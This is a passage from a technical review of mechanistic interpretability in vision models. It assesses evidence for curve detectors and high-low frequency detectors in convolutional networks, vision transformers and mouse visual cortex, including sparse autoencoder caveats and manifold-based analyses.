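The ratings support the use of SAEs on the residual stream, but the neurons in the comparison appear to be the stream's 768 coordinates. As with keys, no nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, so there is little reason to expect the coordinates to be interpretable. Feed-forward neurons, which gave Ghiasi and colleagues their best pictures, would have been a stronger baseline. The raters also saw no units from a convolutional network, so their scores can't be compared with scores for GoogLeNet.

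### How much a sample of 200 can miss

Suppose a layer's dictionary contains a family of ten curve detectors, and the annotators examine 200 of its f features at random. The chance that they see at least one member of the family is

1 − C(f − 10, 200) / C(f, 200),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. The paper's appendix marks the dictionary sizes on charts without listing them, but the numbering of individual features gives minimum sizes. Numbering starts at zero, so a feature with number 1,438 means that the dictionary has at least 1,439 entries. A larger dictionary would lower both the chance and the expected number in this table.

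| Layer of the supervised ViT | Feature number in the paper | Smallest possible dictionary | Chance of seeing at least one of the ten | Expected number seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 658 | 659 | At most 97% | At most 3.0 |
| 3 | 1,438 | 1,439 | At most 78% | At most 1.4 |
| 8 | 3,063 | 3,064 | At most 49% | At most 0.7 |

In layer 3, annotators would have at least a 22 percent chance of missing the family completely. Even when they found it, they would usually see only one or two members, too few to recognize a set that covers all orientations. If a family doesn't appear in the annotations, that is therefore weak evidence that the layer lacks it. The evidence is even weaker for high-low frequency detectors, because annotators could have labeled one as texture or "miscellaneous" without noting the contrast between its two sides.

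Annotating the entire dictionary would solve the sampling problem, but a dictionary is only one possible description of a layer. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. Two of these SAEs, each with 131,000 features from a feed-forward layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of their features. TopK autoencoders, the kind the Yonsei group used, depended more on the starting weights than ReLU autoencoders did. A search for a missing feature should therefore cover several dictionaries for each layer. Finding a feature in just one dictionary still shows that the layer has a direction that responds in that way.

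The layer may also contain information that no single dictionary feature can isolate. Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that one unit of a ReLU autoencoder can pick out a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates all its examples from everything else. Suppose a layer stores a curve's orientation as an angle around a centre point and its contrast as the distance from that point. A straight line can cut off the high-contrast curves near one orientation, but the faint ones lie close to the centre, next to faint curves of every other orientation. Isolating the whole wedge of curves near that orientation would take two units, counting only the curves that activate both. In a TopK autoencoder, a feature also stays at zero whenever k others have higher scores, so a faint curve in a busy patch might not register.

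### Does a readable feature show that the model learned something?

The strongest doubts about SAEs concern the features they do find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on versions of them with random weights. In many settings, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of both about equally well, and an automatic procedure scored their features as similarly interpretable.

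A network with random weights still passes on information about its input, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can pick up regularities in that input. In a random ViT, the patch embedding would give similar patches similar vectors, so an SAE might well find a feature for plain green patches. A colour feature in the first layer is therefore weak evidence that training produced anything. The forehead feature in layer 5 is harder to explain this way, because it responds to animals that look quite different from one another.

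Heap and colleagues recommend routinely running the same analysis on randomized models. The Yonsei group's blind ratings lack this control, since the features and the neurons came from the same trained networks. The control for universality would be to train the same autoencoders on an untrained ViT and count its curve features. If a full family appeared there too, finding one in a trained ViT would be evidence more about photographs than about what vision transformers learn.

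Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the autoencoder instead of the model, forcing either its feature directions or its activation patterns to take random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well when the researchers used the features to edit a model's behaviour. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features while explaining about 71 percent of the variance. The Yonsei group's autoencoders had to meet a stricter standard of reconstruction, but good reconstruction alone does not guarantee that the directions are right.

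Some evidence from vision points the other way. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained SAEs on the class token at all 40 layers of a large DINOv2 model. They checked whether the ImageNet classes that activate a feature make up a category in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning in a hierarchy. Of 491,520 SAE features, 479 matched a category almost completely, compared with 6 of 491,520 random directions and none of the model's 61,440 original coordinates. A feature that responds to only one class automatically counts as a match, but layer 36 alone had 90 features that exactly covered categories with several classes, such as whales or woodwind instruments.

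Random directions would rarely produce such matches, so these autoencoders found real structure in the model. But the result does not extend to curve detectors. Olson and colleagues found little feature activation in the early layers, and the class token is a poor place to look for a local edge or curve. Their random directions also came from a trained model, so the comparison does not answer Heap and colleagues' objection.

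For low-level features in a ViT, it is better to test each feature more strictly than by checking whether its top patches look alike. One such test uses drawn stimuli, but a feature that passes it may still play no part in what the model computes. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, a study of language models, Liu and Deng (2026) criticize inferring a feature's meaning from its activations alone. They analyze its weights and then remove the feature to see what changes. For a curve feature, the equivalent would be to remove it and check whether later features for longer curves or round objects respond less.

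## Curve detectors tested with drawn stimuli

Experimenters can set the radius and orientation of a curve they draw. Nobody has recorded these for the curves in photographs that activate a neuron, and the photographs also contain many other things. Neuroscientists have long used drawn shapes to study cells in the visual cortex, and in 2020 Cammarata and colleagues used them to study the curve neurons of InceptionV1.

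### The original experiments

Cammarata and colleagues studied ten neurons in layer mixed3b and made four claims about them. Three (causality, generality and purity) are conditions a single neuron has to meet. The fourth, family, is that the neurons together cover all orientations.

The first test used photographs. Neuron 3b:379 fires in only about 11 percent of cases, and usually weakly, so Nick Cammarata sampled the same number of images from each band of activation to include enough strong responses. He then sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. His four groups were curves near the neuron's preferred orientation, curves more than 45 degrees from it, imperfect curves, and unrelated images. The groups separated cleanly by activation, with curves near the preferred orientation activating the neuron most strongly.

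The weak responses were harder to interpret, because many of those images had no curve that Cammarata could see. To judge how much these responses mattered, the group weighted each response by its size. A response of 500 at one position in a thousand adds 0.5 to a neuron's average, as much as a response of 5 at one position in ten. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of the neuron's activity. The true share may be higher, because when the researchers traced which inputs from the previous layer had activated the neuron, they found faint curves in many of the images that had seemed unrelated.

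Photographs with clear curves are rare, so the group then drew curves, varying orientation and curvature separately, and recorded the neuron's response to every combination. The best drawings activated the neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. They resembled the images that feature visualization had constructed for the neuron. This supports the causality claim, since neither method depends on what usually accompanies curves in photographs. Filling in the shapes or changing their colour had little effect on the response.

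The neuron responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and even straight edges produced a partial response if they had the right orientation. It might therefore have been detecting anything with the right orientation, curved or not. To test this, Cammarata and colleagues drew angles made of two straight lines. The neuron responded when either line matched the direction of its preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle came closest to that curve. When they rounded off the corner in steps, the strongest response increased with each step. The neuron evidently prefers curves, although it also responds to shapes that resemble them.

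Barely visible changes in a drawing's orientation or curvature sometimes shifted a detector's response by several standard deviations. A test with only a few drawings could therefore misjudge the detector if those drawings happened to produce unusually strong or weak responses.

To compare the neurons, the group introduced the radial tuning curve, a circular plot in which the angle is the orientation of the drawn curve and the distance from the centre is the neuron's response. A detector for one orientation appears as a single petal. The petals of the mixed3b neurons cover most of the circle, with two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Some of the missing orientations are covered by "double curve" neurons, each of which responds to two quite different orientations.

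Neighbouring layers look different. In conv2d2 and mixed3a, many curve neurons have a second, weaker petal on the opposite side of the circle, which the group called an echo. In mixed4a, some apparent curve detectors respond to particular objects. From its tuning curve alone, one of them looked like a detector for upward curves with confusing extra responses, but photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle.

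### Autoencoder features fill the gaps

If the double curve neurons are a product of superposition, a sparse autoencoder should be able to separate the two curves. Liv Gorton tested this in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. For mixed3b, the autoencoder used only the branch of 96 neurons that contains the curve detectors, and it had 768 features, eight times the number of neurons. Gorton then repeated the drawn-curve experiment on the features, varying orientation and radius and measuring responses in standard deviations.

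Some features closely matched the known neurons. Others responded to orientations for which the layer has no neuron, and their petals filled several of the gaps. Neuron 359, a double curve neuron, split mainly into two single curve features and one feature that still responded to both curves. Gorton suspected this last feature was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity. As the penalty increased, the maximum response of the double feature fell and those of the two single features rose.

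Gorton presents these results as examples and doesn't count the new detectors or measure how much of the circle they cover. Autoencoders trained later on the whole layer also showed that features spread across branches more than Gorton had expected, so a dictionary for one branch can miss some. Still, tests with the same drawings identified both the known neurons and the new features in the same network, so the gaps came at least partly from looking at single neurons. A search through a vision transformer's neurons could therefore find a curve family with missing orientations even if the model represents all of them.

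### The test in a vision transformer

The closest retest in a vision transformer is in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, by the Yonsei group that catalogued 6,600 autoencoder features. While annotating features by hand, the researchers came across some that seemed to respond to curves and then made radial tuning curves for them.

They drew images in which each patch contains a curve, and varied the curves' angle and curvature. For each feature and angle, they took the highest activation at any patch in any image with that angle. If z(x, p) is the feature's activation at patch p of image x, the plotted value is

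T(θ) = max over images x with angle θ of [ max over patches p of z(x, p) ].

The result is a family of petals like the one in InceptionV1. Each feature responds to its own range of angles, and the researchers report that together the features span the full circle. The features are in what the researchers call the second layer of the supervised ViT-B/16. Since the paper numbers layers from zero, this could mean layer 1 or layer 2. The only curve detector the researchers name at about this depth is in layer 2.

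The paper doesn't report how many detectors there are or measure the gaps between them, so their coverage can't be compared precisely with that of InceptionV1's ten neurons. The family may be larger than the plot suggests, because the plotted features may all come from the 200 that the group annotated in that layer, which would make them a sample of a larger dictionary. If the layer is layer 2, the dictionary has at least 580 entries, since the named curve detector is number 579. Under both assumptions, the full dictionary would probably contain about three times as many curve features as the sample, or more.

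Because this test takes the maximum, a feature has a narrow petal only if no patch in any drawing at the other angles activated it strongly. With 196 patches per image and several curvatures per angle, there were many chances for a stray response to widen the petal. The narrow petals are therefore good evidence that the features are selective for orientation.

However, the maximum is a poor measure of how reliably a feature responds at its preferred angle. A feature with an activation of 5 for every curvature at every patch would have the same plotted value as one with an activation of 5 for a single curvature at a single patch and zero otherwise. The second case could hardly occur in a convolutional network, because the same weights apply at every position. A vision transformer adds a position embedding to each patch, so a detector could work in one part of the image and fail in another.

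The TopK autoencoder may also have made the petals narrower. As a curve turns away from one feature's preferred angle, a neighbouring feature can push it out of the top k, and the autoencoder then sets it to zero even if the underlying activations change smoothly.

### Curves that fit inside a patch

The drawings also limit which curves the features can be said to detect. A patch is 16 pixels wide, so the largest quarter circle that fits inside it has a radius of 16 pixels, about a quarter of the 60-pixel radius typical of the mixed3b detectors. An arc with a 60-pixel radius is almost straight within one patch, so the visibly curved drawings must have been much tighter. They may correspond better to the smaller curves that InceptionV1 detects in earlier layers.

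A vision transformer needs attention to combine edges from several patches into a longer curve, but not to detect a curve inside one patch. The experiment therefore shows that a network without convolution can learn a family of small curve detectors, but it does not test whether that family includes detectors for curves that cross patches.

Even for small curves, the position on the patch grid matters. The same model has a corner detector that stops responding when the grid splits the corner, and a curve detector could fail in the same way. Moving each drawing one pixel at a time until the curve crosses into the next patch would test this. If the response drops sharply, the feature detects a pattern within a single patch, and the rest of the network would have to piece together curves that cross a boundary.

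The table compares the evidence for Cammarata's four claims in the two networks, with the patch grid as an additional condition.

| Claim | InceptionV1, ten neurons in mixed3b | Supervised ViT, second-layer features |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | Drawn curves and constructed images both activate the neurons; rounder shapes work better than angles | Drawn curves activate the features; no comparison with drawn angles |
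| Generality: radius | Responses plotted for each curvature | Curvature varied, but only the highest response plotted |
| Generality: colour, brightness, fill | Tested | No test reported |
| Purity | One neuron checked on over 800 photographs at all levels of activation | Annotators looked at the strongest images and patches |
| Family | Most orientations covered, with gaps | Full circle covered, according to the authors; no count or measure of gaps |
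| Position on the patch grid | No patch grid | Each curve stayed inside one patch |

The missing angle test is the most important omission for showing that curves themselves make these features fire. The Yonsei group also found features for V shapes and L-shaped corners in their models. A detector for a blunt corner might respond to a tight curve pointing in the same direction, and its tuning curve would look much like a curve detector's. The photographs that led annotators to call these features curve detectors make it less likely that they detect corners, but rounding off drawn angles, as Cammarata and colleagues did, would settle the question.

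Whether the transformer's units respond only to curves also remains open. The annotators viewed mainly the strongest examples, so they would have missed a second function that appears only at lower activations.

The appendix extends the feature catalogue to CLIP and DINOv2 but reports no tuning curves for either. Both models have line and shape features in proportions similar to those in the supervised model. The "line" category includes both curved and straight structures, so these proportions don't show whether CLIP has a full family of curve detectors, a few isolated ones, or none. The drawn-curve evidence for vision transformers therefore comes from one architecture with one training objective.

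### One loop instead of many detectors

Both retests treat each curve detector as a separate feature and test whether there are enough detectors to cover all orientations. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), including Nick Cammarata, argue that the separate detectors in InceptionV1 are partial views of a single structure.

Turning a curve through 360 degrees brings it back to where it began, so if the network's activations change smoothly as the curve turns, they trace a closed loop. This loop is a simple example of a manifold, a smooth curve or surface within the much larger space of possible activations. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) cites growing evidence that neural networks represent many concepts as manifolds, whereas sparse autoencoders are usually designed on the assumption that each concept has its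 own direction.

A standard autoencoder can approximate a loop only by placing directions around it. Suppose the loop is a circle of radius 1, and a dictionary covers it with n evenly spaced directions, only one of which can be active at a time. Each point on the circle is at most 180/n degrees from the nearest direction, so the part that direction can't reproduce has length at most sin(180°/n). The squared error is at most 9.5 percent with ten directions and 2.4 percent with twenty. A larger dictionary therefore tends to contain more curve detectors even though the network has not changed. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, describes this in its post on the method as tiling a manifold with redundant features.

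Fel and colleagues replace single directions with blocks of directions. Each block g has a small matrix D_g, whose b rows are directions in activation space, and a code z_g of b numbers. The method keeps the k blocks whose codes have the greatest length ‖z_g‖ and reconstructs the activation as

x̂ = Σ_g z_g D_g,

where the sum runs over those k blocks. The length of the code indicates how strongly a concept is present, and the position within the block indicates which version of it. For curves, that position could specify the orientation.

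On artificial data made by summing known manifolds, three versions of the method recovered 93 to 97 percent of each manifold's variance in a single block, compared with about 53 percent for a TopK autoencoder. The data followed the method's assumptions, so this shows that the method works when they hold. InceptionV1 was a harder test because no one had designed the network to contain known manifolds.

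There, one block stayed active for curves of every orientation, where the neurons and autoencoder features had each covered a narrow range. Fel and colleagues had given the block 16 dimensions, far more than a plain circle needs. They swept drawn curves through all orientations, recorded the block's contribution m(θ), and split it into Fourier modes:

m(θ) = c + Σ_ω ( p_ω cos ωθ + q_ω sin ωθ ).

Here c, p_ω and q_ω are fixed vectors, and mode ω completes ω cycles while the curve makes one full turn. The first three modes account for 59, 18 and 12 percent of the variance, or 89 percent together.

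### What the three modes do

Rotating a curve from 0 to 180 degrees makes it bulge the opposite way. The first mode's coordinates, (cos θ, sin θ), change from (1, 0) to (−1, 0), so they distinguish the two curves. The second mode cannot distinguish them because its coordinates, (cos 2θ, sin 2θ), are (1, 0) for both. The third mode repeats every 120 degrees.

Neither higher mode could identify a curve's direction alone, but they can narrow a detector's tuning. The table is for a hypothetical neuron that prefers 0 degrees and adds the cosine coordinates of all three modes with equal weights.

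| Orientation of the curve | cos θ | cos 2θ | cos 3θ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | 0 |
| 90° | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 120° | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 180° | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

With only the first mode, the neuron would respond to any curve less than 90 degrees from its preferred orientation, but with all three modes, the response drops to zero at 45 degrees. A ReLU removes the negative values, which leaves a single petal and a bump of less than 0.06 between 120 and 135 degrees on either side.

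To make a detector for another orientation θ₀, the neuron needs different weights on the same coordinates, because

cos ω(θ − θ₀) = cos ωθ₀ · cos ωθ + sin ωθ₀ · sin ωθ.

Three modes provide six coordinates, two per mode. Ten neurons, or any number of autoencoder features, can respond to different orientations by combining those six numbers in different ways. A neuron with most of its weight on the second mode would respond about equally to opposite curves. Fel and colleagues use this to explain an earlier observation that some curve neurons' responses repeat every 180 degrees. The echoes in conv2d2 and mixed3a could have the same cause, with the second mode contributing less.

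### How strong the evidence for the loop is

Any response that depends on an angle can be split into Fourier modes, so finding several of them is not remarkable in itself. Fel and colleagues therefore checked whether noise or their own method could have produced the higher modes. They fed the trained block an input that contained only the first mode, plus random noise as strong as everything they had removed. The second and third modes each held 0.04 percent of the variance, compared with 18.3 and 12.0 percent for the real activations.

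The network's raw response to the drawings, without the block, also contains these modes, with shares of 43.6, 25.9 and 16.8 percent. The block preserves the modes but gives the first one a larger share than it has in the raw response. The percentages from a block should therefore not serve as exact targets for another model, especially if researchers use a different method there.

The check doesn't rule out the possibility that the structure could come from the stimuli rather than from training. When a drawn curve turns through a full circle, its pixel values trace a closed loop and contain several Fourier modes before any network processes them. A network with random weights would transform this loop into another one. To show that training produced the structure in InceptionV1, researchers would have to compare that structure with those in an untrained copy of the network and in the pixels.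 The original curve neurons provide some independent evidence, since they respond to curves in photographs and ignore much else. But this supports the detectors more directly than it supports any particular mixture of modes.

The loop may not be specific to curves, since a block that is active at all orientations could also respond to straight edges or corners. Cammarata and colleagues ruled out a simple edge detector by rounding off angles. The corresponding test for the loop would be to repeat the sweep with angles and see whether the block's code becomes shorter.

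### What this changes for vision transformers

If the loop is the right description, the number of curve detectors in a ViT matters less than the shape of its response as a curve rotates. Two autoencoders trained on the same layer could divide the circle into different numbers of features, such as eight and twenty, without either number being a property of the model. If one autoencoder had no feature for a particular orientation, that would not show that the model fails to represent it. The complete circle of petals that the Yonsei group found is also compatible with a single loop, which their autoencoder may have split into separate features.

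Researchers could look for the loop without an autoencoder by drawing a curve with a 60-pixel radius, turning it in small steps, and recording the residual stream at a token on the curve. They would repeat this with the drawing shifted relative to the patch grid, average the results, and calculate the share of variance in each mode. If the loop had a strong first mode, the layer would distinguish opposite curves. If only the even modes were strong, the layer would represent edge orientation but not which side the curve bulges toward. Comparing the averages with the results for individual shifts would also show how much of the response depends on the grid, which no published tuning curve for a ViT shows.

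Nobody appears to have used drawn curves to test for curve detectors in a vision transformer. Fel and colleagues applied their method to DINOv3, a vision transformer trained on images without labels. The method's blocks could each hold up to 16 dimensions but used between two and four on average, so features with an internal geometry seem to be common in this model. The team also rendered twelve three-dimensional objects under a moving sun and found one block that follows the amount of sunlight and another that follows the cast shadow, regardless of the object. But they did not run a sweep of curves through the model, and they used patch activations from the final layer, while curve detectors should be in the early layers.

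The closest test in early layers is in *IRIS* (Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested vision transformers on gratings, parallel light and dark stripes that fade out towards the edges. The gratings varied across 36 orientations, five stripe widths and four stripe positions. The models included OpenCLIP (a CLIP-style ViT), a supervised ViT, two generations of DINO, MAE (which learned to fill in hidden patches) and AIMv2 (which learned by predicting image patches and text in sequence).

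One of their measures, the representational similarity score, comes close to a test for a loop. It is the correlation, across all pairs of gratings, between the distance separating the model's two activation vectors, averaged over patches, and the difference between the two orientations. Gratings at 0 and 90 degrees should be farthest apart, and those at 0 and 170 degrees close together, because turning a grating by 180 degrees gives the same orientation again. A high score therefore means the model arranges orientations in a circle.

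In most of the models, the score rose in the early layers and fell later. It stayed high until about 60 percent of the way through the DINO models but dropped sharply after about 10 percent in AIMv2. In MAE, it was still rising at the last layer. The circular arrangement of orientation is therefore not unique to convolutional networks, and it also appears in OpenCLIP.

Gratings cannot show whether a network represents curves. A grating looks the same after half a turn, so the response to it can contain only even modes, counted over a full turn. This excludes the first and third modes, which together hold 71 percent of the variance in InceptionV1's curve block. The first mode separates a curve from one facing the opposite way. A network with only straight-edge detectors could therefore score well on gratings.

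Mohan and colleagues also measured individual units, and for this test they included an untrained network, which the curve studies lack. In OpenCLIP's largest tested model, many feed-forward neurons were selective for orientation before training, so random weights alone can produce some orientation tuning in a vision transformer. Training increased the number of selective neurons in the early and middle layers and reduced it in the deep ones. The selectivity index first subtracts each unit's lowest response, so a neuron whose response varies between 10.0 and 10.1 gets the same score as one that varies between 0 and 10 in the same pattern. This may be one reason so many untrained units count as selective.

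## High-low frequency detectors: direct and indirect tests

Researchers have tested curve detectors with drawn stimuli in at least one vision transformer. No paper appears to report the same kind of test for high-low frequency detectors, although a thesis or forum post might. The available evidence comes from a detailed study of convolutional networks, several studies of how vision transformers handle fine and coarse detail, and a 2026 finding in the mouse brain.

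### Fifteen neurons and two kinds of texture

Spatial frequency is the number of times a pattern repeats over a given distance. Fine texture has a high spatial frequency, and a blurred background has a low one. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Ludwig Schubert, Chelsea Voss and colleagues examined the fifteen neurons in layer mixed3a of InceptionV1 that respond to a change between high and low frequency. These neurons respond to photographs of sharp objects in front of blurred backgrounds, but also to the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen and to the text of a watermark. Since they can fire where the texture changes inside a single object, they aren't simply detectors of object boundaries.

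To test the neurons directly, Schubert and colleagues generated images in which a fine pattern meets a coarse one along a straight line. They rotated the images and varied the ratio between the two frequencies, to check that the orientation effect did not depend on one pair of patterns. Each neuron responded most strongly to a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen covered the full circle, as a family of curve detectors does.

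A network could build such a family in at least two ways. It could combine earlier units that already respond to a change of texture in a particular direction, or it could take units that respond to fine or smooth texture regardless of direction and arrange them on opposite sides. The weights from the previous layer, conv2d2, support the second. For a detector that prefers fine texture on the left, most of the strongly connected input neurons either excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, or do the reverse. The input neurons fall into the same two groups across all the detectors.

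### How the factorization separates them

Schubert and colleagues checked the two groups with a one-sided non-negative matrix factorization. Let W_d,c(i, j) be the weight from input neuron c to detector d at position (i, j) in the filter. The method looks for the best approximation of the form

W_d,c(i, j) ≈ S_d,1(i, j) · C₁(c) + S_d,2(i, j) · C₂(c).

C₁ and C₂ are lists with one number per input neuron, and all the detectors share them. Each S is a small map, specific to one detector, that shows where in its field of view the listed neurons excite or inhibit it. Only the maps can contain negative numbers. Conv2d2 has 192 neurons, so a detector with a three-by-three filter has 1,728 weights. The factorization replaces them with 18 numbers specific to that detector and two shared lists of 192.

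A made-up example shows why the sign rule matters. Suppose a detector has only four inputs and two positions.

| Input neuron | Weight on the left | Weight on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Fine texture A | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| Fine texture B | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Smooth texture A | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Smooth texture B | −0.3 | +0.3 |

If the lists could contain negative numbers, one list would be enough. Multiplying (0.9, 0.6, −0.4, −0.3) by +1 on the left and −1 on the right reproduces the table, but that list would mix fine and smooth texture in one factor. With only non-negative numbers, the method needs two lists, (0.9, 0.6, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.4, 0.3), with opposite maps. The real maps were also nearly mirror images.

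Any detector whose weights change sign from one side to the other would produce two such lists, whatever its inputs responded to. Schubert and colleagues therefore needed a separate test to show that the lists correspond to high and low frequency. They showed the network images filled with a single texture and measured the combined response of the neurons in each list. The texture's orientation had little effect on either response, but one was stronger for high frequencies and the other for low ones.

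Schubert and colleagues recovered similar components in other networks that lack InceptionV1's bottleneck, a narrow intermediate step between conv2d2 and mixed3a. This is evidence against the possibility that the bottleneck, which is already a kind of factorization, produced the result in InceptionV1.

In the next layer, mixed3b, eight of the 20 neurons with the largest weights from the detectors detect boundaries of some kind. Many of the later neurons respond regardless of which side has the fine texture. For example, vertical high-low frequency detectors of both polarities strongly excite 3b:345, which detects vertical boundaries.

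### Matches in other convolutional networks

The matches in other networks are individual neurons, not combinations of neurons chosen to resemble the originals. Depth in the table is the layer's number divided by the total number of layers.

| Network | Depth | Orientations | Separate high- and low-frequency components |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | 33% | Full circle | Yes |
| AlexNet | 29% | Full circle | Yes |
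| InceptionV4 | 33% | Full circle | Not reported, but found in InceptionV3 |
| ResNetV2-50 | 29% | Full circle | Yes |
| AlexNet trained on Places | Not given | Three candidates | Not reported |

This is better evidence for universality than the curve detector examples in *Zoom In*, because it covers whole families and part of the circuit that builds them. The Places result is weaker, with only three candidates (down-up, left-right and up-down). But all five networks are convolutional.

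### What ViT feature lists leave out

The most likely place to find high-low frequency detectors in a vision transformer is the catalogue of 6,600 autoencoder features in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*. The paper mentions low-frequency textures among the features that ViTs share with convolutional networks, and these would supply one of the detectors' two components. It doesn't mention a detector for a change in frequency.

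The catalogue's categories would also tend to hide a high-low frequency detector. The definition of "colour" explicitly includes abrupt colour transitions, but "texture" covers only recurring textures and repetitive patterns. The authors promised to release all their annotations. Searching the written descriptions for texture on one side would be an easy first step, though it could not rule the detectors out.

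### Do vision transformers use fine detail?

Several studies have compared how much vision transformers and convolutional networks depend on different spatial frequencies. Ghiasi and colleagues found that the transformers' predictions depend far less on high-frequency information than the convolutional networks' predictions do.

*Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022) compared how well vision transformers and convolutional networks classify filtered photographs. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies. A low-pass filter keeps only the low-frequency waves, which blurs the image, and a high-pass filter keeps only the high-frequency ones. ViT-B classified low-pass images better than a ResNet did, but it did worse than convolutional networks on high-pass images. Three later transformers (ConViT, Swin and Twins) were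 about as accurate as ViT-B on low-pass images and more accurate on high-pass ones. The paper attributes this improvement to a convolution-like operation in ConViT and to the use of feature maps at several scales in Swin and Twins.

*Inception Transformer* (2022) similarly concluded from Fourier spectra that ViTs capture low frequencies well but few high ones. To address this, it proposed sending some of each layer's channels through max-pooling and convolution and the rest through attention.

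One proposed explanation is that attention acts as a low-pass filter, because averaging over tokens reduces the differences between them. But these are differences between patches. Stripes four pixels wide fit inside a 16-pixel patch, and the patch's vector can encode their presence no matter how slowly the vectors vary across the image. Averaging would blur the boundary between striped and plain patches. This could make a high-low frequency detector less precise, although the residual stream also carries each patch's earlier vector forward.

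We can't tell from the accuracy figures whether the detectors exist. Low-pass filtering removes the fine texture from one side of every high-low frequency boundary, leaving nothing for the detectors to respond to. High-pass filtering turns the smooth side blank grey and also removes much of the shading and colour that a classifier might use. In both cases, the experiment measures the whole network's accuracy on filtered photographs, which could be high or low whether or not the network has the detectors.

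### Decoding frequencies from CLIP and DINOv2

A more recent study looked inside the networks. Kitessa and Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, tested whether a simple linear formula can recover an image's frequency content from a ViT's activations. They converted 10,000 photographs to greyscale and divided each one's Fourier spectrum into 12 bands, from coarse to fine. For band k, they calculated

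E_k = (energy in band k) / (total energy, excluding average brightness).

They then fitted a linear regression for each band on 80 percent of the images and measured the correlation between predicted and actual values on the rest. They repeated this at four stages of two CLIP ViTs and one DINOv2 model, using photographs from ImageNet and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

Averaged over the bands, the correlation was between 0.26 and 0.42 just after the patch embedding, between 0.71 and 0.76 halfway through the network, and between 0.52 and 0.63 after the last layer. Correlations in the middle layers were high in every band, including the finest. CLIP's final projection into the space shared by images and captions barely changed the correlation. Information about fine texture is easy to read out from the middle layers of vision transformers, however they use it to classify images, if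 at all.

Kitessa and Zhao attribute the low correlations at the first stage to the small area that each patch covers, but a simpler explanation is that they averaged the embeddings of all the patches. Because the embedding is linear, this gives the same result as embedding the average patch. Fine stripes fall at different positions in different patches, so they largely cancel out in the average. The fine texture may therefore be present in the individual embeddings and disappear only when they are averaged.

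The measurements also omit the spatial arrangement of high and low frequencies, which is what a high-low frequency detector detects. Flipping an image with fine texture on the left and smooth texture on the right leaves the energy in each of the 12 bands unchanged, because the bands record neither position nor direction. A detector that prefers fine texture on the left should respond to the original image but not to the flipped one. A model could therefore predict all 12 bands perfectly without having any unit that distinguishes the two images.

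### A similar finding in the mouse brain

Some neuroscientists had suggested to Olah and colleagues that biologists might later find high-low frequency detectors in animals. *Zoom In* describes a successful prediction of this kind as "extremely strong evidence" for universality.

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) report something close to this in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. They then trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response to any image. They used this model to search for the image that would excite a neuron most, and then for 20 images that were as different from one another as possible but would each still produce at least 85 percent of the maximum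 response.

For many neurons, one side of the field of view always contained the same pattern in these images, while the other could contain any piece of a particular texture. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance. When they showed the 20 images to the same mice, the neurons responded on average at 75 percent of the level for the best image, fairly close to the prediction. They also composed new images with one fixed side and one textured side, which were 86 percent as effective as the original 20. Images made entirely of texture were only 31 percent as effective.

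In about 77 percent of neurons, the variable side preferred higher frequencies than the fixed side, and in about 5 percent it preferred lower ones. To test frequency directly, the team took bird outlines from photographs and filled the bird and the background with striped patterns. They gave the patterns equal average brightness and contrast and blurred the border between them. A quarter of the images had one pattern throughout. In the others, the two regions differed in frequency, orientation or both.

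For 99.1 percent of the 1,200 neurons, the most effective image contained a boundary. The boundary involved a difference in frequency for 77.5 percent of all neurons and a difference in orientation for 59.9 percent. Two of the three equally large groups of boundary images had a frequency difference, so a boundary image picked at random would have one about 67 percent of the time. The preference for frequency differences is real but moderate, and much weaker than the preference for boundaries.

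The team ran this experiment only on the model, which is itself a convolutional network, so the preference for boundaries could come from the model. But they also simulated two classical kinds of visual neuron and trained the same type of model on the simulated responses. Most of these simulated neurons preferred a single pattern throughout, so the model does not create the preference for boundaries by itself.

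Ding and colleagues describe their result as closely parallel to high-low frequency detectors, and both kinds of unit also seem to help find the edges of objects. An important difference is that the low-frequency side of a mouse neuron prefers one particular pattern, whereas the low-frequency component in InceptionV1 responds to smooth texture at almost any orientation. The mouse study also doesn't show that separate high- and low-frequency cells feed the bipartite neurons. Its researchers traced connections between neurons in one mouse, but used them to show that neurons tend to tolerate more variation than the neurons that send them signals. The prediction in *Zoom In* therefore roughly holds for what the units respond to, but remains untested for the circuit.

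The finding in mice makes it less likely that these detectors are a by-product of training on labelled photographs, since mice had no such training. It is weaker evidence about vision transformers, because neurons in the visual cortex, like convolutional filters, each respond to a small region of the visual field. If the detectors develop because of this arrangement, a vision transformer might not have them.

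### A test for a vision transformer

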